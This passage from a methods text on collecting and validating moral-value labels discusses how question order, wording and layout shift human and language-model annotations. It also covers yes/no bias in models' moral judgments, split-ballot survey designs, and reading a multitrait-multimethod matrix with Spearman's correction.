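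The two wordings may not always mean the same thing. Mandel argued in 2014 that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, it is rational to prefer the certain option in one version and the gamble in the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the pattern should then have been just as strong for scenarios that people saw second, but those answers moved toward an even split. The same dispute can arise over value labels. If readers take deference to be something more than respect, different answers to "Does the writer respect authority?" and "Does the writer defer to authority?" reflect two constructs and not a framing effect.

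### Whether most judgments survive a change of frame

Philosophers care about these effects because a judgment that depends on irrelevant wording seems untrustworthy. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that most judgments would not change with order or wording. She cites a 1996 experiment by Haidt and Baron in which participants read about a man who lies about a defect in the car he is selling. When participants first read that the buyer was a stranger and later that she was a friend, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse. In the opposite order, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton infers that order determined the judgment of 22% of people and that the other 78% would have judged the same either way. Across the studies with significant effects of order or wording, an average of 80% would have judged the same. She adds that researchers tend to use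 strange and difficult dilemmas, so everyday judgments may be more stable.

McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups doesn't show how many people would change their minds. The 22 points are a net figure, since some people may switch in each direction. With rates of 88% and 66%, anywhere from 22% to 46% of people could answer differently in the two orders. The 80% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate, at least for the studies it covers. Only testing the same people in both conditions can narrow the range of 22% to 46%. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's *Moral framing effects within subjects* did this for four kinds of framing effect. In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) reply differently to the philosopher Joshua May, who holds that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments in small ways. They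 dispute his estimates, but argue that framing would cause trouble even if he were right.

Annotation needs a stricter standard than the debate about intuitions does. Andow points out in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing can change the strength of an intuition even when the intuition is stable. An annotator who gives a text 5 for care in one order and 4 in another still thinks it expresses care, but her score has moved by a quarter of the range on a five-point scale. If all the annotators see the texts in the same order and their scores shift in the same way, they will agree on a score that includes the shift.

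### How the layout of a task changes people's labels

Survey researchers have known for decades that question order changes answers. More recently, some have run the same experiments on annotators who label tweets for offensive language and hate speech. This task is similar to labeling values because both require a contestable judgment about a short text.

In 2022, Beck and colleagues varied whether annotators were asked about hate speech and offensive language on one screen or two, and in which order. Annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hateful when asked about hate speech first and 39.3% when asked about it second. Asking about offensive language first did not raise that label, which annotators gave to 33.8% of tweets, compared with 35.4% when hate speech came first.

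In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) introduced that term for the effect of data collection methods on labels and on the models trained with them. They randomly assigned 917 crowdworkers to five versions of a tweet-labeling task. In every version, three people labeled each of the same 3,000 tweets, using the same definitions and examples.

| Layout of the task | Marked offensive | Marked hateful |
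|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators used the hate and offence labels least often when both appeared on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is the most common because it takes the fewest clicks. Some annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, while others may have looked harder for a difference between hate and offence because they saw both words at once. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. In three of the four comparisons of order, annotators used a label less often when its question came second, which boredom may partly explain.

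The changes in percentages show a push toward or away from a label. It is harder to tell whether the layouts also changed the labels of particular tweets. Kern and colleagues took the majority label for each tweet in each version and compared versions with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. For offensive language, alpha between the one-screen layout and the other four averaged .65, compared with .72 among those four. Alpha was lower for hate speech, from .48 to .60. But each version had its own annotators, and a majority of three is a noisy label. No second group of annotators labeled the same version, so much of the disagreement could come from the annotators rather than the layout.

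Kern and colleagues also trained a separate language model on the labels from each layout and tested it on the labels from every layout. If a layout had consistently shifted the labels for certain kinds of tweet, a model trained on that layout should have predicted its labels best. The models did no better on their own layout than on the others. This is weak evidence for the simpler effect, because each model learned from just 2,250 tweets. The effects may also be larger here than in ordinary data, because the researchers deliberately included many tweets on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

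### How the layout changes language models' labels

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They used 12 task designs with the same definitions and basic instructions. The designs combined three arrangements of the questions (separate requests, or one request with either question first) with two ways of presenting tweets (singly or in batches of six), and half of the designs also asked for a confidence score. Each model labeled every tweet three times in every design, which produced about 756,000 labels for each category.

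The table gives each model's kappas, averaged over designs, with medians in the last row. The first column shows agreement among the three runs of one design, using a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels. The second shows agreement between a model's majority labels from different designs, and the third shows agreement between those labels and the human majority.

| Model | Same design, repeated | Different designs | Human majority |
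|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | .93 | .84 | .59 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .94 | .79 | .54 |
| Llama 4 | .97 | .77 | .50 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | .87 | .77 | .56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .79 | .74 | .54 |
| Mistral Large 3 | .92 | .68 | .47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .46 | .35 | .34 |
| Median, all models | .91 | .76 | .54 |

Every model agreed most with itself when rerun in the same design, less with itself in another design, and least with people. Repeatability was a poor guide to agreement with people. Llama 4 was the most repeatable model, at .97, but it matched the human majority less well than Llama 3.1 70B, which was much less repeatable. If a team ran one model several times in one design and reported a kappa of .91, that figure would measure the stability of the whole procedure, including whatever the design contributes.

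Different thresholds also lower kappa, so the fall from .91 to .76 does not show that the designs shifted particular tweets. If one design marks 30% of tweets as hateful, and another marks the same tweets plus a further 10%, their kappa is .78. Thresholds did move, with the share of tweets marked hateful ranging from 14.5% to 53.0% across all combinations of model and design. Batches of six lowered the share marked offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average, and asking for confidence raised it by 2.3. The direction of an effect could also vary by model. Batching raised the share of hate speech labels in three models and lowered it in four.

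Reiter and colleagues also compare this variation with sampling error. Once they counted differences between runs, designs and models, the variance of the estimated share of offensive tweets was 76.7 times what sampling alone would produce. For hate speech it was 110.6 times. These ratios depend heavily on the number of texts, because sampling error shrinks as texts are added. With 200 tweets instead of 3,000, the first ratio would be about 6. The margin of error for offensive tweets, which grew from 1.5 to 12.8 percentage points, is more useful.

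Reiter and colleagues compared the models with Kern and colleagues' annotators to see whether people are equally sensitive. They used only the six designs that did not ask for confidence, because nobody had asked the annotators for it.

| Spread between designs (standard deviation) | People, five versions | Models, six designs |
|---|---|---|
| Share marked offensive | 3.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Share marked hateful | 2.7 points | 5.1 points |

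The models look 1.4 and 1.9 times as sensitive to layout as people, but the comparison favours people. Each human figure averages about 180 annotators, so individual reactions mostly cancel out, whereas the spread for the models includes each model's own reaction. The designs also differed. The evidence is firmer that people and models can react in opposite ways. Presenting both labels together lowered the share that people marked as offensive by 6.0 points and raised the share that models marked by 2.7 points. A shared layout can therefore increase agreement among people and among models while reducing agreement between the two groups.

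A model's stated confidence does not replace testing several designs. On average, it differed from the rate of agreement with another design by only about 5 or 6 points, but from the rate of agreement with an individual human annotator by 16 to 22. Confidence did help identify tweets whose labels changed between designs. Such a tweet had lower average confidence than one with an unchanged label in about 93% of comparisons for GPT-5.4 and around 70% for Llama 3.1 8B. Confidence also depended on the design, falling by 6.6 points for offensive language when tweets came in batches.

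These findings do not show how much layout affects labels for care, fairness or authority. Reiter and colleagues held the wording constant and did not test whether any design captured hate speech correctly, so a design on which the models agree could still be the wrong one. They also did not vary the order of mild and vicious tweets, as the dilemma studies did with their cases. But offensive language and hate speech are related concepts that can occur in the same text, much like care and fairness, and annotators need a threshold for both. There is no obvious reason why question order and layout would affect those labels but not value labels. The size of the effects could differ, because some values are much rarer than offensive language and an annotator may face several value questions about each text instead of two. Language models may also lean toward "yes" or "no" whatever the question,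 which a change of layout would not reveal.

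## Collecting labels so that order and wording can be separated from value

Annotators must see texts in some order and answer questions in some wording, so a team cannot remove the influence of either. But it can randomise order and wording so that annotators no longer share the same shifts in their scores. It can also cross them, collecting labels under every combination of the conditions it wants to compare, to measure the shifts.

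### Randomising and crossing

The software shuffles the texts separately for each annotator, so the text about the nurse follows a story about torture for one annotator and one about a birthday party for another. Shuffling turns the shifts into noise but does not reveal how large they were, because they look like any other disagreement between annotators.

To measure the shifts, the team can draw two random sequences and give each to half the annotators. In the invented example of order effects, two annotators' scores correlated at .6 if they had the same sequence and at .4 if they had different ones. The difference of .2 estimates the shift's share of the variance. Comparing average scores could miss the shift, because order may raise the scores of some texts and lower those of others. The team can run this test in a pilot and then give each annotator a separate random order in the main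 study.

When there are only a few possible orders, assigning them at random can leave them unbalanced. The questions about care, fairness and authority have six possible orders. If the software picked one at random for each of the 50 crowdworkers who rate texts, care could easily come first for 22 of them and authority for only 12. Counterbalancing prevents this by giving each order to eight or nine crowdworkers. Care then comes before authority for about half of the crowdworkers.

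In the pairwise format, the team can arrange the pairs so that every text comes first in exactly five of its ten comparisons per value, which is always possible when each text has an even number of comparisons. It can also add a term to the Bradley-Terry model for the advantage of coming first:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_i - \theta_j + \delta$$

Text $i$ is the one annotators see first. If the first of two evenly matched texts wins 60% of the time, $\delta$ is ln 1.5, or about .41. Without this term, a text that always came first would score about .41 too high, on a scale where the true positions have a standard deviation of about 1. With 1,000 choices per value, the first text's overall share of wins has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the team would notice a preference this strong.

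The names of the options can also affect answers, at least those of language models. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgments do not hold, because the way researchers presented the options biased the results.

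Opposite wordings help detect a habit of saying yes. The team could ask some crowdworkers "Does this text express authority?" and others "Is authority absent from this text?" A habit of saying yes raises the authority score under the first wording and lowers it under the second, so it largely cancels out in the average. This works only if the two questions are true opposites. "Does the writer respect authority?" and "Does the writer defy authority?" are not opposites, because the right answer to both is "no" for a text about the weather.

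The team should also vary each feature independently. If everyone who got the second wording also saw "no" listed before "yes", a difference between the groups could come from the wording or from the order of the answers. Crossing two wordings with two orders gives four versions and separates the effects. Each version has only a quarter of the annotators, but every annotator still contributes to both comparisons.

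### Repeating a question without tiring people

Survey researchers usually study people, so they need each person to answer in every format. A pilot for the European Social Survey asked about satisfaction with the economy, the government and democracy, using three response scales for each, so each person gave nine answers to three questions. *The development of the program SQP 2.0* (Saris, Oberski and colleagues, 2011) describes two problems with this classical design. It burdens people, who may stop trying to answer well. They may also remember an earlier answer and repeat it, which makes two formats appear to converge even if they would have produced different judgments.

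Time between the repetitions helps. According to Saris and Gallhofer's textbook, *Design, Evaluation, and Analysis of Questionnaires for Survey Research*, researchers can repeat a question after 25 minutes if they ask similar questions in between. That solves the problem for a second measurement but not for a third. Researchers with a panel of repeat participants can spread the measurements over several occasions, but most don't have one.

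In 2004 Saris, Satorra and Coenders proposed the split-ballot multitrait-multimethod design, which divides people into random groups and gives each group only two of the three formats. The table shows how many people would answer in both formats of each pair if the people who wrote the 200 invented texts labeled their own.

| Design | Formats per author | Formats 1 and 2 | Formats 1 and 3 | Formats 2 and 3 |
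|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 3 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Split-ballot, three groups | 2 | 67 | 67 | 66 |
| Split-ballot, two groups | 2 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The European Social Survey adopted the two-group version so that everyone would answer the same main questionnaire, which used the first format. A supplementary questionnaire then used the second format for one group and the third for the other. Nobody answered in both the second and third formats, so researchers must infer the correlation between them from a statistical model.

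*The split-ballot multitrait-multimethod approach* (2011) reports that this inference often fails in practice because the calculations reach no solution or an improper one, such as a negative variance. In its simulations, three groups worked better than two, although two could work well under some conditions. A team that can choose should therefore use three groups.

For most value labels, the team does not need a split-ballot design, because different crowdworkers can label the same text in each format, as in the invented study. The design is useful when only one person can supply the label, such as the text's author, or when the study compares people instead of texts. It is also unnecessary for language models if each request starts a new conversation, because an earlier question then can't affect the answer.

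Several kinds of error can affect the same answer. People may tend to agree with statements, give answers that make them look good, and react to the length of the scale. Cernat and Oberski's *Estimating stochastic survey response errors using the multitrait-multierror model* (2022) presents a design for estimating these errors together, whereas most methods consider one at a time.

Suppose a survey of people's own values crosses two scale lengths, positive and negative wording, and two question orders, giving eight versions of each question. Each person answers only two versions, chosen at random, to avoid repeating the question six more times. With 280 people, each version gets 70 answers, but only about ten people answer any given pair of versions. Researchers therefore have to combine the pairs in one model and assume that each error works in much the same way across them.

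It helps to estimate errors together because one can affect another. In a 2018 working paper with the same title, the difference between 11-point and 2-point scales was one of the largest sources of error and also changed how much answers leaned toward what was socially desirable. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* describes a similar design, used in two waves of a Finnish online panel, that estimated the tendency to agree, the effect of the method and random error together while limiting carryover from one answer to the next.

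### Models that answer "no" to opposite questions

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) used opposite wordings to compare language models with people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the method with someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. It is contradictory to answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call to help and when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping.

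The two wordings also separate a preference for "no" from a preference for doing nothing. A model that answers "no" to leaving could have either preference. Doing nothing requires a "yes" to the second question, so only a model that prefers "no" would answer "no" again. Cheung and colleagues found that the models usually favoured inaction more than people did, and that most were biased toward "no", while people were not.

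The researchers tested 474 people in one study of this bias and 491 in another, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. According to 404 Media, people's answers to the Reddit dilemmas differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the "yes" and "no" versions. For the four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1), the gap ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

The bias may come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed strong biases toward inaction and "no". The version without that training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This is good evidence about Llama, but it comes from only one family of models.

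### Separating stance from the pull of the format

A model that answers "no" to two opposite questions may favour the word "no", its position, or rejecting a proposal. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these causes. The experiment tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 moral dilemmas, in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. It ran 1.35 million trials, each in a new conversation.

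Each dilemma has two courses of action. One causes harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other follows the rule. Huang's basic unit is the flip pair, two versions of a question that differ in one feature of the format. For the pair "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", let $p_+$ be the probability that the model favours the greater-good course when "yes" supports it, and $p_-$ the probability when "no" supports it. Then

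$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

where $z$ is the model's stance on the dilemma and $b$ is the pull of the format. Both run from −1 to 1.

Suppose a model answers "yes" 90% of the time when asked if it approves of a course of action and 60% of the time when asked if it opposes it. Answering "no" to the second question favours the course, so the model favours it 90% of the time under the first wording and 40% under the second. Then $p_+ = .9$ and $p_- = .4$, which gives $z = .3$ and $b = .5$. The model mildly supports the course but has a strong tendency to answer "yes". A model with the same stance and no such tendency would favour the course 65% of the time under either wording.

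This pull can still come from the word "yes" or from its position, if "yes" is always listed first. Huang therefore also reversed the order of the answers. Let $d_{yf}$ be the pull when "yes" comes first and $d_{nf}$ the pull when "no" comes first. Then

$$b_{\text{position}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{yf} - d_{nf}), \qquad b_{\text{word}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{yf} + d_{nf})$$

and the two add up to $d_{yf}$, the figure a researcher would get from testing only the usual order. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off, that figure was −.91, which divides into −.21 for position and −.70 for the word. The model was drawn to the word "no" and to whichever answer came last. With "yes" first, "no" was also last, so the two pulls worked together. With "no" first they opposed each other, and the total pull would have been about −.49.

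The table compares three models with reasoning off. The position figure for GPT-5.6-Luna is the difference between two published figures, and Haiku's parts do not sum exactly to its total because of rounding.

| Model | Pull with "yes" first | Position | Word | Pull toward affirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −.91 | −.21 | −.70 | +.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −.74 | −.33 | −.40 | +.03 |
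| GPT-5.6-Luna | −.08 | −.05 | −.03 | +.42 |

The last column comes from a further test in which the models had to answer "A" for yes and "B" for no, or the reverse. Huang crossed the verb ("approve" or "oppose"), the meaning of the letters and the order of the answers, which makes eight versions. Balancing all eight cancels any preference for a letter or a position and leaves the preference for affirming whatever the question proposes, which Huang calls verdict attachment. Luna's was +.42 (95% interval .27 to .58), although its yes/no answers had looked almost unbiased.

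This result is harder to interpret than the split between word and position. Affirming always means answering "yes" in a yes/no question, so a tendency to affirm should also have appeared in the word column. If the effects add, a nearly equal bias toward the word "no" must have hidden it in Luna's answers. Otherwise, the tendency to affirm may arise only when letters replace words.

The wording also matters. Luna's verdict attachment ranged from +.16 to +.42 across all five sets of labels that Huang crossed in this way and all three reasoning settings. But when he reversed the whole question instead of changing one verb, the attachment fell to between +.07 and +.13 with reasoning off, and the intervals included zero. Much of the +.42 therefore seems to depend on the words "approve" and "oppose". A team that balanced only yes/no questions would still have missed a large bias in the letter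 format.

Answering "no" to both questions may be sincere, because a person might neither approve nor oppose. But a neutral model should also have chosen the letter for "no" both times, which would have made its verdict attachment negative. Sonnet 4.5's was close to zero, which is some evidence that it wasn't neutral, though that figure covers only 11 dilemmas. The split between word and position is also less certain than the exact figures make it look, because Huang had complete, usable answers for only 43% of the planned sets of questions.

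Reasoning changed the biases but did not remove them all. It brought Sonnet 4.5's total pull .70 closer to zero. Luna's total pull stayed between −.07 and −.09 at all three reasoning settings even though its verdict attachment fell from .42 to .22, so a researcher who tracked only the total would have missed this improvement.

### Why clear cases hide the bias

The pull of a format shows up mainly when a model is undecided. Huang describes this with

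$$p_\pm = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's stance as measured by rating scales, $m$ is the strength of the format's pull and $s$ is how gradually the answers change with the stance. Suppose $m$ is .2 and $s$ is .25. If the model is undecided ($\theta = 0$), the two probabilities are .690 and .310, so $b$ is .38. If it strongly favours one course ($\theta = .8$), they are .982 and .917, and $b$ is only .065. The format pulls just as hard in both cases, but the second leaves little room for the answers to move.

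A small average $b$ can therefore reflect either robustness or pulls that clear cases hide. GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning off was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no pull, which is good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small average, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. Under Huang's model, Gemini's small average comes from opposing pulls that the clear cases mostly hid.

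A team that tests its wording only on obvious examples of care will therefore probably underestimate the pull of the wording, so it should include borderline texts. Suppose the invented team asks five crowdworkers whether each text expresses authority and five others whether authority is absent from it. The standard error of $b$ is as high as .32 for a single text but only about .02 for the average over 200 texts. The team could measure the overall pull well, but it could not tell which texts the wording affected most.

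### Whether different formats recover the same judgment

Huang also measured each model's stance in two other ways. The models rated how acceptable each course was, using 24 versions of the question with different scales, wordings and directions. They also stated a decision in their own words, with no answer options. Two other language models from different companies recorded which course each free-text answer chose. Both found a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 answers, and they never recorded opposite choices for the same answer.

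Across the dilemmas, the free-text stances correlated with the ratings at a median of .87, and equally well with $z$, the stance from opposite questions. This is strong evidence of convergence because the three formats share neither a scale nor a set of answer options. It also suggests that a yes/no question can measure a model's stance if the researcher balances its wording and order.

Most analyses used 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two about veterinary medicine. With so few dilemmas, a correlation of .87 for a single model has a 95% interval of about .68 to .95, despite the 1.35 million trials. Huang's own 95% intervals are also somewhat too narrow, since they contained the true value about 90% of the time in a simulation.

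The stances are relative to each model, so a score of .3 for one model may not mean the same as .3 for another. Because all the dilemmas lie on one dimension, from following rules to serving the greater good, Huang's experiment can separate a model's stance from the format but cannot show whether the formats distinguish one value from another. A study of care, fairness and authority would need to measure all three values in every format.

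Formats converged much less in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, by van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026). They collected 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models decided whether the narrator, the other person, both or neither was at fault. For 100 of these, the researchers compared the usual instructions, which asked for a verdict and then an explanation, with three alternatives. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

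| Change to the instructions | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8% |
| Same instructions in a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the dilemma | 55.0% |

When the researchers repeated the usual instructions three times on the full set of dilemmas, the verdict varied in 8.3% of cases. The changes in the table are larger, but that comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers chose the 100 dilemmas so that each of the four verdicts was equally common. In the full set, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other person, and those verdicts were by far the most stable. The smaller sample therefore has a larger share of dilemmas with less stable verdicts, and its verdicts would probably have varied more even with identical instructions.

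The 55% also partly reflects how the researchers scored free answers. A language model sorted them into verdicts, and when two people sorted a sample of 100, they agreed on only 66.1%. About a fifth of the free answers to the original dilemmas gave no verdict at all. But the models' answers changed in a consistent direction. Across the larger sample of 1,200 original and altered dilemmas, models put the fault on the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases under the usual instructions and in only 9.2% without instructions. They tended to offer support and practical advice when they could answer freely.

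Free text agreed with the other formats in Huang's experiment but not in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Huang told the models that they had to decide and asked for a single course of action, so the free-text question had the same content as the ratings and the yes/no questions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave no instructions, which let the models give advice instead of a judgment. The two experiments also measured agreement differently, and stances can correlate highly across dilemmas even when some individual verdicts change.

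This supports the wording of the free-text question in the invented study, which asks crowdworkers about the writer's moral view rather than just for their thoughts. If some crowdworkers wrote advice for the nurse, low agreement between the free-text answers and the ratings would be weak evidence about whether either format measures care.

### Recording each assignment

The team can use these designs only if it knows what each annotator saw. For every label, it should record the annotator, the text, the exact wording and order of the questions and answers, the text's place in the sequence, and the time. It can then compare annotators who had the same order with those who did not, or check whether labels drift as people get tired. It can also catch mistakes, such as a shuffle that never ran, leaving every annotator with the texts in the same order.

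For labels from a language model, the team should also record the date and the model's version, because Huang found that a model's behaviour could change while its name stayed the same. It should also record how much reasoning the model did. When Huang requested low reasoning effort from Claude Sonnet 5, the model used no reasoning in 99.1% of trials. A team that recorded only the requested setting could mistake two nearly identical conditions for a test of whether reasoning reduces bias.

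## Building and reading the matrix

The invented team now has nine scores for each of its 200 texts, one for each value in each format. The team correlates every pair of scores across the texts to get a multitrait-multimethod matrix. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) recommends this kind of matrix for checking measures of other qualities, such as coherence and fluency, in machine-written text.

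### The regions of the matrix

In the invented matrix below, R stands for the rating scale, P for pairwise comparison and T for free text.

| | R care | R fair. | R auth. | P care | P fair. | P auth. | T care | T fair. | T auth. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R care | (.72) | | | | | | | | |
| R fairness | .54 | (.72) | | | | | | | |
| R authority | .40 | .43 | (.72) | | | | | | |
| P care | **.42** | .21 | .04 | (.58) | | | | | |
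| P fairness | .21 | **.42** | .08 | .34 | (.58) | | | | |
| P authority | .04 | .08 | **.42** | .14 | .19 | (.58) | | | |
| T care | **.36** | .18 | .04 | **.42** | .21 | .04 | (.40) | | |
| T fairness | .18 | **.36** | .07 | .21 | **.42** | .08 | .22 | (.40) | |
| T authority | .04 | .07 | **.36** | .04 | .08 | **.42** | .08 | .11 | (.40) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which the team estimated by splitting each format's crowdworkers into halves. The three triangles just below them show same-method correlations, such as the .54 between care ratings and fairness ratings.

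The rest of the matrix is three square blocks, each comparing two formats. The bold figures in a block are its validity diagonal, the correlations between two measures of the same value. The figures on either side of the diagonal are the cross-method, cross-value correlations, such as the .21 between care ratings and fairness comparisons. The correlation between fairness ratings and care comparisons is also .21 to keep the example simple, but in real data the two would usually differ a little.

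### Campbell and Fiske's four criteria

Campbell and Fiske judge a matrix by four criteria:

1. The correlations on the validity diagonal should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to justify further study.
2. Each of them should be higher than the cross-method, cross-value correlations in its row and column of the block.
3. Each should also be higher than the same-method correlations of the two measures it connects.
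4. The values should correlate in the same pattern in every triangle, whatever the method.

The first criterion concerns convergent validity, and the others concern discriminant validity.

The invented labels converge, since all nine correlations on the validity diagonals are .36 or .42. With 200 texts, the 95% interval for .36 is about .23 to .47, which excludes zero. Campbell and Fiske set no threshold for "large enough", but a correlation of .36 is modest. It means that a text's rating for a value accounts for 13% of the variance in its free-text score for the same value.

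Across methods, labels for the same value also correlate more strongly than labels for different values. The gap is smallest between ratings and free text, where the same-value correlation is .36 and the correlation between care and fairness is .18. The 95% interval for that gap runs from about .02 to .34, so the formats seem to distinguish care from fairness, though perhaps only slightly. Authority is easier to distinguish, since none of its cross-method correlations with other values exceeds .08.

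Real measures often fail this comparison, even though it may look easy to pass. Campbell and Fiske cite Mayo's 1956 study of 166 people, which compared peers' ratings of intelligence and effort with objective measures. The ratings correlated respectably with the objective measures, at .46 for intelligence and .40 for effort. But the objective measure of effort correlated more strongly with peers' ratings of intelligence, at .46, than with their ratings of effort.

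The ratings fail the comparison with same-method correlations. Each measure has two validity correlations, one with each of the other two formats, and each must exceed both of the measure's same-method correlations with the other two values. With three values, that makes 12 comparisons per format.

| Format | Validity correlations | Same-method correlations | Comparisons passed |
|---|---|---|---|
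| Rating scale | .42, .36 | .54, .43, .40 | 2 of 12 |
| Pairwise comparison | .42, .42 | .34, .19, .14 | 12 of 12 |
| Free text | .36, .42 | .22, .11, .08 | 12 of 12 |

A text's care rating correlates more strongly with its fairness rating (.54) than with its care score from pairwise comparisons (.42). Some failures of the criterion are trivial, such as .42 against .43, and even the difference between .54 and .42 has an interval of about −.02 to .26. But the criterion requires the validity correlations to be higher, and there is no sign that they are for ratings.

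The likely cause is that the same crowdworkers rate a text for all three values in one task. In a 1954 study by Borgatta that Campbell and Fiske discuss, observers rated 125 people on popularity and on expansiveness, or how much they liked others. When the same observers rated both qualities in one task, the qualities correlated at .84 in one situation and .73 in another. When people gave information about each quality in separate tasks, the correlations were .47 and .32.

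Care and fairness correlate at .21 when one is measured by ratings and the other by comparisons, so the two values probably overlap in these texts. They correlate at .54 when both are measured by ratings, which suggests that much of that correlation comes from the shared method. The team can estimate the method's share of the variance from the whole matrix.

Care and fairness correlate most strongly in all nine triangles, followed by fairness and authority, then care and authority. This consistency is encouraging but weak evidence, because each triangle contains only three correlations. Campbell and Fiske had 231 correlations per triangle in their ratings of 22 traits of psychology students, and they correlated the figures in one triangle with those in another. The pattern in students' self-ratings correlated at .84 with the pattern in their teammates' ratings. The two cross-method triangles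 between these sources correlated with each other at .63.

Campbell and Fiske point out that even a matrix that meets all four criteria can distinguish a trait only from the other traits in the matrix. The invented matrix, for example, cannot show that the care scores differ from scores for sadness or writing quality. Harvey and colleagues describe a check that helps with such cases, which is to train a model on the annotations and see whether it can predict something they should not contain. If the invented care labels predicted how well written a text was, their discriminant validity would be in doubt.

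### Correcting for unreliable scores

Noise lowers the correlations in the matrix by different amounts, because the formats differ in reliability. Spearman's correction, published in 1904, estimates the correlation that two measures would have without noise:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r_{11}\,r_{22}}}, \qquad \text{for example} \qquad \frac{.42}{\sqrt{.72 \times .58}} = .65$$

Here $r$ is the observed correlation, and $r_{11}$ and $r_{22}$ are the reliabilities. The .65 estimates how strongly care ratings and care comparisons would correlate if the team could average over an unlimited number of crowdworkers.

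| Formats | Observed | Corrected | 95% interval, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating and comparison | .42 | .65 | .46 to .84 |
| Rating and free text | .36 | .67 | .40 to .94 |
| Comparison and free text | .42 | .87 | .56 to 1 |

After the correction, comparisons and free text seem to agree with each other better than either agrees with ratings. Noise in the free-text scores had hidden this. The ratings also look better than before, now passing eight of their 12 comparisons, and all four failures involve care and fairness. Their same-method correlations rise only to .75, .60 and .56, because ratings are the most reliable format and need the least correction. Campbell and Fiske warned that low reliability in one test can exaggerate the apparent method variance in another.

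But the corrected figures are much less certain than the observed ones. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, notes that the usual interval treats the reliabilities as known, although researchers have to estimate them too. He derives a standard error that includes this uncertainty:

$$SE^2 = \frac{s_r^2}{r_{11}r_{22}} + \frac{r^2}{4\,r_{11}r_{22}}\left(\frac{s_1^2}{r_{11}^2} + \frac{s_2^2}{r_{22}^2}\right)$$

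where $s_r$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard errors of the observed correlation and the two reliabilities. The intervals in the table use this formula and assume roughly normal scores. For comparisons and free text, the usual method would give .63 to 1 instead of .56 to 1.

When a value is rare, its free-text scores cluster at zero, so the assumption of normality may fail. In Moss's simulations with non-normal scores, a true correlation of .90 and reliabilities of .60, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 52% to 82% of the time. His own interval contained it 87% to 92% of the time, still below the intended 95%.

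A corrected correlation can exceed 1. In one of Moss's examples, 488 sixth-graders completed two self-concept questionnaires. The scores correlated at .57 and the reliabilities were .56 and .55, which gives a corrected correlation of 1.03. In the invented study, if the team had estimated the reliability of free text at .30 instead of .40, its corrected correlation with comparisons would have been 1.01. An estimate of .30 would not be surprising, because the standard error of that reliability is about .08.

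The corrected correlation also depends on which reliability is used. If the team had split the two coders instead of the people who wrote the descriptions, and obtained a reliability of .80 for free text, the corrected correlation with comparisons would be .62, not .87.

Spearman's correction also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. This is reasonable when the measures come from different invented formats, because each format has its own crowdworkers, but not when both are ratings. The ratings have an error variance of .28, so if the errors in care and fairness ratings correlate at .20, shared error accounts for about .06 of the observed .54. The corrected correlation should then be about .67 instead of .75, about equal to the corrected validity correlations. The remaining failure of the ratings may therefore come partly from the habits of particular crowdworkers. Using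 separate panels for care and fairness would show how much of it does.

Finally, the correction removes noise but not method variance, so it magnifies any reaction that both formats elicit along with their agreement about care. The corrected figures also assume perfectly reliable labels, which don't exist in practice. They help show whether two formats measure the same thing, but the observed .36 and .42 are more relevant to anyone who plans to use the free-text labels.

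### Two matrices from 1959

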